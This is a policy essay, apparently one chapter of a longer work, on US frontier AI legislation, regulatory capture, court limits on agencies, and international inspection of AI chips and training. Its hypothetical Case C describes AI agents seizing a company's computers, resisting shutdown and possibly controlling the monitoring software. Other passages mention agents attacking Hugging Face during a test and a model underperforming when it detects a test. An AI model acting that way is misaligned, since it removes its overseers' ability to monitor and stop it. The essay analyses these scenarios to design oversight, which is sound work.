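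Hashim and colleagues report that the Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline builds on the voluntary White House accord. A company that wants government contracts or export permission may well obey such senior officials. But without a law, nobody outside the government can easily tell what a company has to do, or challenge an unfair demand.

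### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) want to give the federal government clearer powers. On 19 November they published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, followed by a discussion draft that is not yet a bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would license models, as the strongest federal AI bills so far. Both would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

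The regulator would set binding standards instead of leaving each developer to decide what is good enough. If it required four weeks of outside testing, every developer would have to comply, even one whose own framework was vaguer.

**Government evaluators could work inside companies.** Because the government would employ them, a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. They could also see problems before a release. In Case A, the intrusion into Hugging Face, an evaluator with access to several OpenAI teams might have connected warning signs that the company's staff did not.

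*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal and compares the evaluators to bank and nuclear examiners, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The comparison works well for security and management, which examiners already know how to inspect, but less well for judging whether a model would deceive its developer, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

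Jacobs says **emergency halt orders** would apply when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger". Like other powers limited to imminent danger, they would probably come too late for open weights. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary would normally need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

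**Limits on the growth of capabilities** are the draft's most unusual provision. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. Pacing is meant to give safety research and regulators time to catch up.

A regulator could try to limit what models can do. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on a set of tests, and the law allows an increase of 10 points a year. The company can't know before training whether its next model will score 70 or 80. If it scores 80, the company has already broken the limit, even if it never releases the model. Companies would also have a reason to seek low scores, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability.

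Regulators can limit the computing power that goes into a model more easily than the model's abilities, because computing power is easier to measure. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California officials have proposed letting the state cap how much computing power a company can devote to AI systems that do AI research. Regulators would have to decide which work counts as AI research. If the cap were 10 per cent of a company's computing power, a company could double this research by doubling its data centres. Even under a fixed cap, better algorithms could produce faster progress from the same computers.

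The waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive would limit time instead. He and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, are both mainly worried about AI systems that build their own successors. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be simple to enforce if evaluators could see how a company used its models, but it wouldn't limit the size of each step. A workable law might combine a cap on computing power with tests that trigger a longer wait.

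The draft would combine regulation with developer liability, as Shavell's work recommends. If obeying the regulator protected a company in court, the company would have no financial reason to do more than the standards required.

Most of the duties would start 18 months after the law passed, so if the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. The government would need some of this time to write standards and find evaluators. But Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors as early as next summer, and thinks limits have to be in place within nine months at most. He may well be too pessimistic about the date, but it would still make sense to start simple duties, such as reporting incidents and letting evaluators in, much sooner than the detailed standards.

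The bill may also never pass. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding AI rules and that overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted for the bill, an override would still need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

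### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with company staff that they come to share their views.

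Frontier AI has most of the conditions for regulatory capture. A few rich companies hold most of the knowledge, and they are already helping to write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, under the June draft, CAISI would have worked with the firms it was measuring to decide how to measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's AEGIS draft would restrict the government's power to suspend models, and Hashim argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic may have had good reasons to want a judge involved, but it was proposing limits on its own regulator.

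Evaluators working inside companies would be especially exposed to industry influence. An evaluator on $200,000 might work every day beside people who earn five times as much and could recommend her for a job. Congress could forbid evaluators to work for a developer for two years after they leave the agency, but this would put off some of the best candidates. Rotating evaluators between companies would do less harm to recruitment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. Rotation would also let evaluators compare companies, although they would have to keep each company's trade secrets confidential.

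A regulator should also not have to promote the industry it regulates. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The department has useful experience through CAISI and export controls, but a Commerce Secretary who wants to increase AI exports has a reason not to halt a leading American model.

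A partly captured agency that can inspect a laboratory may still learn more than a court or a journalist would. But the risk of capture is a good reason to keep other checks, such as lawsuits by victims, stricter state laws and protection for whistleblowers, who can report the evaluators as well as the company.

### Expertise and speed

A specialised agency would be limited by what the field knows. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improving AI systems, or even cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities. Hiring more people would not solve this immediately, so a new regulator should be cautious about declaring a model safe.

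A specialised agency could still be useful while the science is weak, because security engineers know how to check whether a test computer can reach the internet, whether login credentials are exposed and whether anyone reads the alerts. Such failures played a large part in Case A.

An agency's slowness is harder to fix. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for a common scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the levels that govern nuclear sites and biological laboratories. That deadline seems optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled how to define the incidents companies must report.

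Scherer suggested letting the agency change its testing rules immediately, then take public comments and hold a vote on whether to keep the change. After the July intrusion, for example, it could have immediately required developers to isolate tests of cyberattack abilities from the internet. This procedure would be risky for permanent rules, because companies might spend heavily to comply with a rule that was dropped a few months later, but the risk seems worth taking for an urgent safety measure.

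### Presidential power and the courts

A president who controlled an agency that can halt models could misuse it. He might threaten a company whose owners had criticised him, or leave a friendly one alone. Evaluators inside companies could also collect information about rivals' plans or customers. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June has already raised suspicions of this kind. In May, Hatheway argued that a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by industry would be no better than relying on chief executives.

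Congress could limit the power without removing it. California's proposal for state halt orders, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, is a useful example. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. If a model were dangerous only because it could use the internet, officials might have to cut that connection instead of shutting the model down. They would also have to investigate afterwards, which should make a politically motivated order easier to expose.

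The traditional American protection is independence, which means that Congress creates a board with several members and lets the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Scherer gives the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as examples. Critics have objected since the 1930s that such agencies form a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government" that voters can't control.

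The Supreme Court accepted this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but has since moved towards the critics. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect an agency's single director in this way. In May 2025 it let President Trump keep two dismissed members of independent labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, though it indicated that the Federal Reserve was a special case. Congress would be wise to assume that the president can dismiss the leaders of any AI agency it creates. It would have to rely more on court review, public reports and career staff whom a president can't easily replace.

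In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. If a law told an AI agency to ensure "reasonable safety", and the agency ordered every developer to stop training for six months, a court would probably question whether Congress had granted such a drastic power. The SAFE AI draft is stronger in this respect because it explicitly provides for halt orders and growth limits.

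*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The FRONTIER Act's July text doesn't define "loss of control", so a judge could reject the regulator's interpretation after a company has already failed to report an incident. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, within limits. That would let the regulator update technical definitions without guessing what a court will accept.

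Fines may be slow as well. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the commission seeks civil penalties. It is unclear how far this applies to AI safety rules. To be safe, Congress could let the agency sue for fines in an ordinary court, and keep halt orders separate so that urgent decisions don't wait for a jury.

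### Applying the design to Case C

In Case C, agents have taken over a company's computers during training, and the staff have tried and failed to shut them down. CAISI could help if the company called, but it cannot require the company to call. The Super Intelligence Force expects to hear about such incidents, and if its leaders found out that a company had kept quiet, they could put a lot of pressure on it.

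Scherer's certificates would do little here, because the company isn't selling the model and nobody outside has been harmed. His testing rules are more relevant. They would exempt developers from strict liability only while testing uncertified systems in a closed environment, and might forbid networked computers or very large amounts of computing power. Applied literally, these limits would exclude all frontier training, which needs thousands of linked chips. A modern version would have to allow connections within the data centre but restrict those to the outside world.

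The SAFE AI draft would deal with secrecy much better. A government evaluator in the building could report the takeover the same day, even if the company wanted to hide it. But if she relied on the company's monitoring software and the agents controlled it, she might see nothing wrong. The binding standards should therefore require that she have access to a separate record of the agents' activity, kept on machines the agents can't reach.

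A halt order addressed only to the developer would be as useless here as under the AI Kill Switch Act. Many developers rent their computers from another company, and the regulator might need the owner of the data centre to disconnect the network or cut the power. Congress would therefore have to extend the emergency power to data centre operators, and the regulator would need to know in advance whom to call.

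The plan could still fail because of timing. If the law passed in July 2027 and the agents took over the following spring, the 18-month delay would still be in effect, and there might be no government evaluator on site to make the decision.

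## International bodies

An American agency could order an American data centre to cut off a model, but it couldn't give the same order in China or Brazil. Some scholars therefore want international bodies to help govern AI. A few such bodies exist, though none can tell a developer or a government what to do.

### Whether national law is enough

The usual argument for international bodies begins with harm that crosses borders. An engineered pathogen spreads wherever people travel, and software agents can reach computers in any country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may therefore fail to control AI risks even inside the country that adopts it. (Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.) This seems right for Case B, the pathogen made with an open-weight model. A country that banned the publication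 of dangerous weights would still get the epidemic if a developer published them elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for bad medical advice, because a country can restrict the sale of a foreign chatbot.

A country that delays a risky model also pays for safety that other countries enjoy. Suppose five countries each have a frontier developer with a risky model. Delaying one model would cost its home country $10 billion and prevent $40 billion of expected harm, which would otherwise fall evenly on all five. A country that delays alone avoids only $8 billion of harm, so it loses $2 billion. If all five delay, each pays $10 billion and avoids $40 billion of harm.

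A country that expected to suffer more than a quarter of the harm would delay its model even without an agreement, so this problem is smaller for large countries. But even a large country may refuse to delay if it thinks a rival will release a similar model anyway, because its delay would then prevent little harm.

Developers and model weights can move between countries. A company that moved abroad would still have to obey European law to sell its model in Europe. Published weights are harder to control, because they can cross a border without a sale.

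The main reply is that a few countries have most of the AI chips and companies, so their national laws affect other countries too. Ho and colleagues point out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregated news report, says the department's rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. If so, the department can influence, without a treaty, who trains models in Malaysia.

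This power has limits. It depends on allies such as the Netherlands, so it already involves some international cooperation. It also gives China a reason to make its own chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, as they tried to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Export controls also don't make American developers more careful, because they only restrict foreigners' access to chips.

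The reply weakens the case for a large global body in the near future. If most frontier developers are in the United States and China, an agreement between those two governments would probably achieve more than a treaty among 190 countries that left one of them out.

### What an international body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight jobs that governments might do together, and group them into four possible institutions:

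| Institution | Main work | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement about benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Political pressure, and too little research to review |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The UN's civil aviation body (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading countries to join, and keeping up with the technology |
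| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share it | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to companies' models |

A scientific commission on AI would have much less research to draw on than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though it seems the easiest international body to create. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison in 2023. If governments nominated the commission's experts, as they do for the IPCC, it would have no well-established science to protect it from politics.

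Setting standards is more ambitious, because countries have to adopt them. Aviation offers one model for encouraging adoption, since countries can refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification. Members of an AI body could likewise refuse AI products from any country whose regulator the body hadn't certified. This might work well on a small country that needs foreign customers, but it would be less effective on the United States or China because their home markets are so large.

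Joint research would help with the problem that a company's rivals can use its safety research for free, which also weakens liability and insurance. But a joint project could draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, where they may learn more by working alongside the people who build the models. Ho and colleagues suggest researchers could divide their time between the project and the developers. They also think outsiders could design tests with ordinary access to a model. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, though it may not need those of the newest and most secret models.

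Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos included emergency response in their 2023 review of proposals for international AI institutions, alongside scientific consensus, standards, enforcement and joint research. A useful example from nuclear law is the convention governments agreed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It requires a country to give prompt warning of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and to say when and where it happened. A similar convention for AI would need an agreed definition of an incident, and even California and New York define the term differently.

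### What nuclear inspectors count

People who want an international body to inspect AI often compare that body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. The agency's inspectors then check that nobody has diverted any of it to a bomb.

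The method resembles a financial audit. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 150, it should have 450 left. If the inspectors measure only 441, the missing 9 kilograms exceed the 8 kilograms that the agency uses as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of material that the country didn't declare.

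Fissile material is unusually well suited to international monitoring. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it, and producing it takes large, specialised plants. It is radioactive, so instruments can identify it. Stealing it also reduces the amount left behind, whereas a thief can copy an AI model's weights without changing the original.

Even so, the accounting isn't perfect. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can also miss what a country never declares. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The programme's discovery led to a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.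 The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it can't force anyone to comply.

A bigger weakness in the comparison with nuclear inspection is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with two of the governments that nuclear inspectors have the least power over.

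### Whether inspectors could count chips and training runs

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material because they are physical objects and few factories can make the most advanced ones. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the House bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. That many chips would be hard to hide because they would fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town.

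However, counting chips doesn't show what people do with them. Unexplained plutonium is suspicious anywhere, but a company might use 32,000 chips to recommend films or forecast the weather, so inspectors would also have to check the training runs.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether countries are following rules on training AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on. Developers would keep records of how they trained their models, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. The sample could be small. If a country had declared a million chips and was using 3,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 3,000. But this works only if the chips save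 genuine snapshots and the country has declared all its chips.

The amount of computing worth monitoring also changes, much faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb has. According to Ho and colleagues, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more people could afford it.

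Counting might still work for a limit on the largest training runs, at least for some years. It would do little about Cases A and C. In Case A, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which takes much less computing than training. In Case C, the company might have declared its training run and kept within every limit before the agents took over its computers.

### What exists in December 2026

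| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assess the evidence on advanced AI | Recommend policies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare methods and test models together | Set binding rules |
| UN scientific panel | Publish yearly assessments | Prescribe policies or study military AI |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange testing practices and warn of incidents | Inspect or give orders to developers |

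The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Governments nominate experts to advise on the report, but its writers decide what goes in. This makes the report quicker to produce than those of the IPCC, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line, but it also makes the report easier for governments to ignore.

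In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its own panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel covers more of the world and has a stronger political mandate, but it also faces more political resistance. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes such institutes as perhaps the first model of AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar form. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers letting them write common standards as well as share tests. This would probably be quicker than the usual process because most of the countries are American allies. But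 most of the institutes, including Britain's, would need a wider mandate from their governments, and China would have little reason to adopt standards it had no part in writing.

This makes the talks between the United States and China more important. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

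The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. If the agents in Case C got out of the company's computers and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating.

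American officials could send that warning only if they knew what had happened. In Case A, even OpenAI didn't know for more than a week, and no federal law yet requires developers to report such incidents. Public statements about the channel also don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

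Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

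UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue between China and the United States would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to setting common standards.

### Sovereignty, verification and speed

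Many governments don't want foreigners to decide how they regulate their own companies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. One democratic argument for this view is that American voters can remove a member of Congress but not an international official. But people in other countries already bear risks from American models without a vote on American law. A body that certified national regulators would intrude less than one that licensed companies, because each country would still write and enforce its own rules.

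Governments also worry that others will cheat, and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring could reveal less to inspectors, but they expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it.

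Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, the newest understanding between the United States and China. VOA notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise may still be worth having, because each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. A similar promise to limit AI training would be much less reliable, because the country that cheated might gain a lead.

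International bodies are also slow. The wider nuclear inspections came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Ho and colleagues observe that a frontier model can be outdated and widely available within a year. They suggest a small group of countries could deal with urgent risks first and admit others later, though countries that had no say at the start may be harder to recruit.

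Governments can move faster under the right conditions. In 1987, they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of those chemicals, and some were already working on substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product ready to sell instead, so they have much more to lose from a limit.
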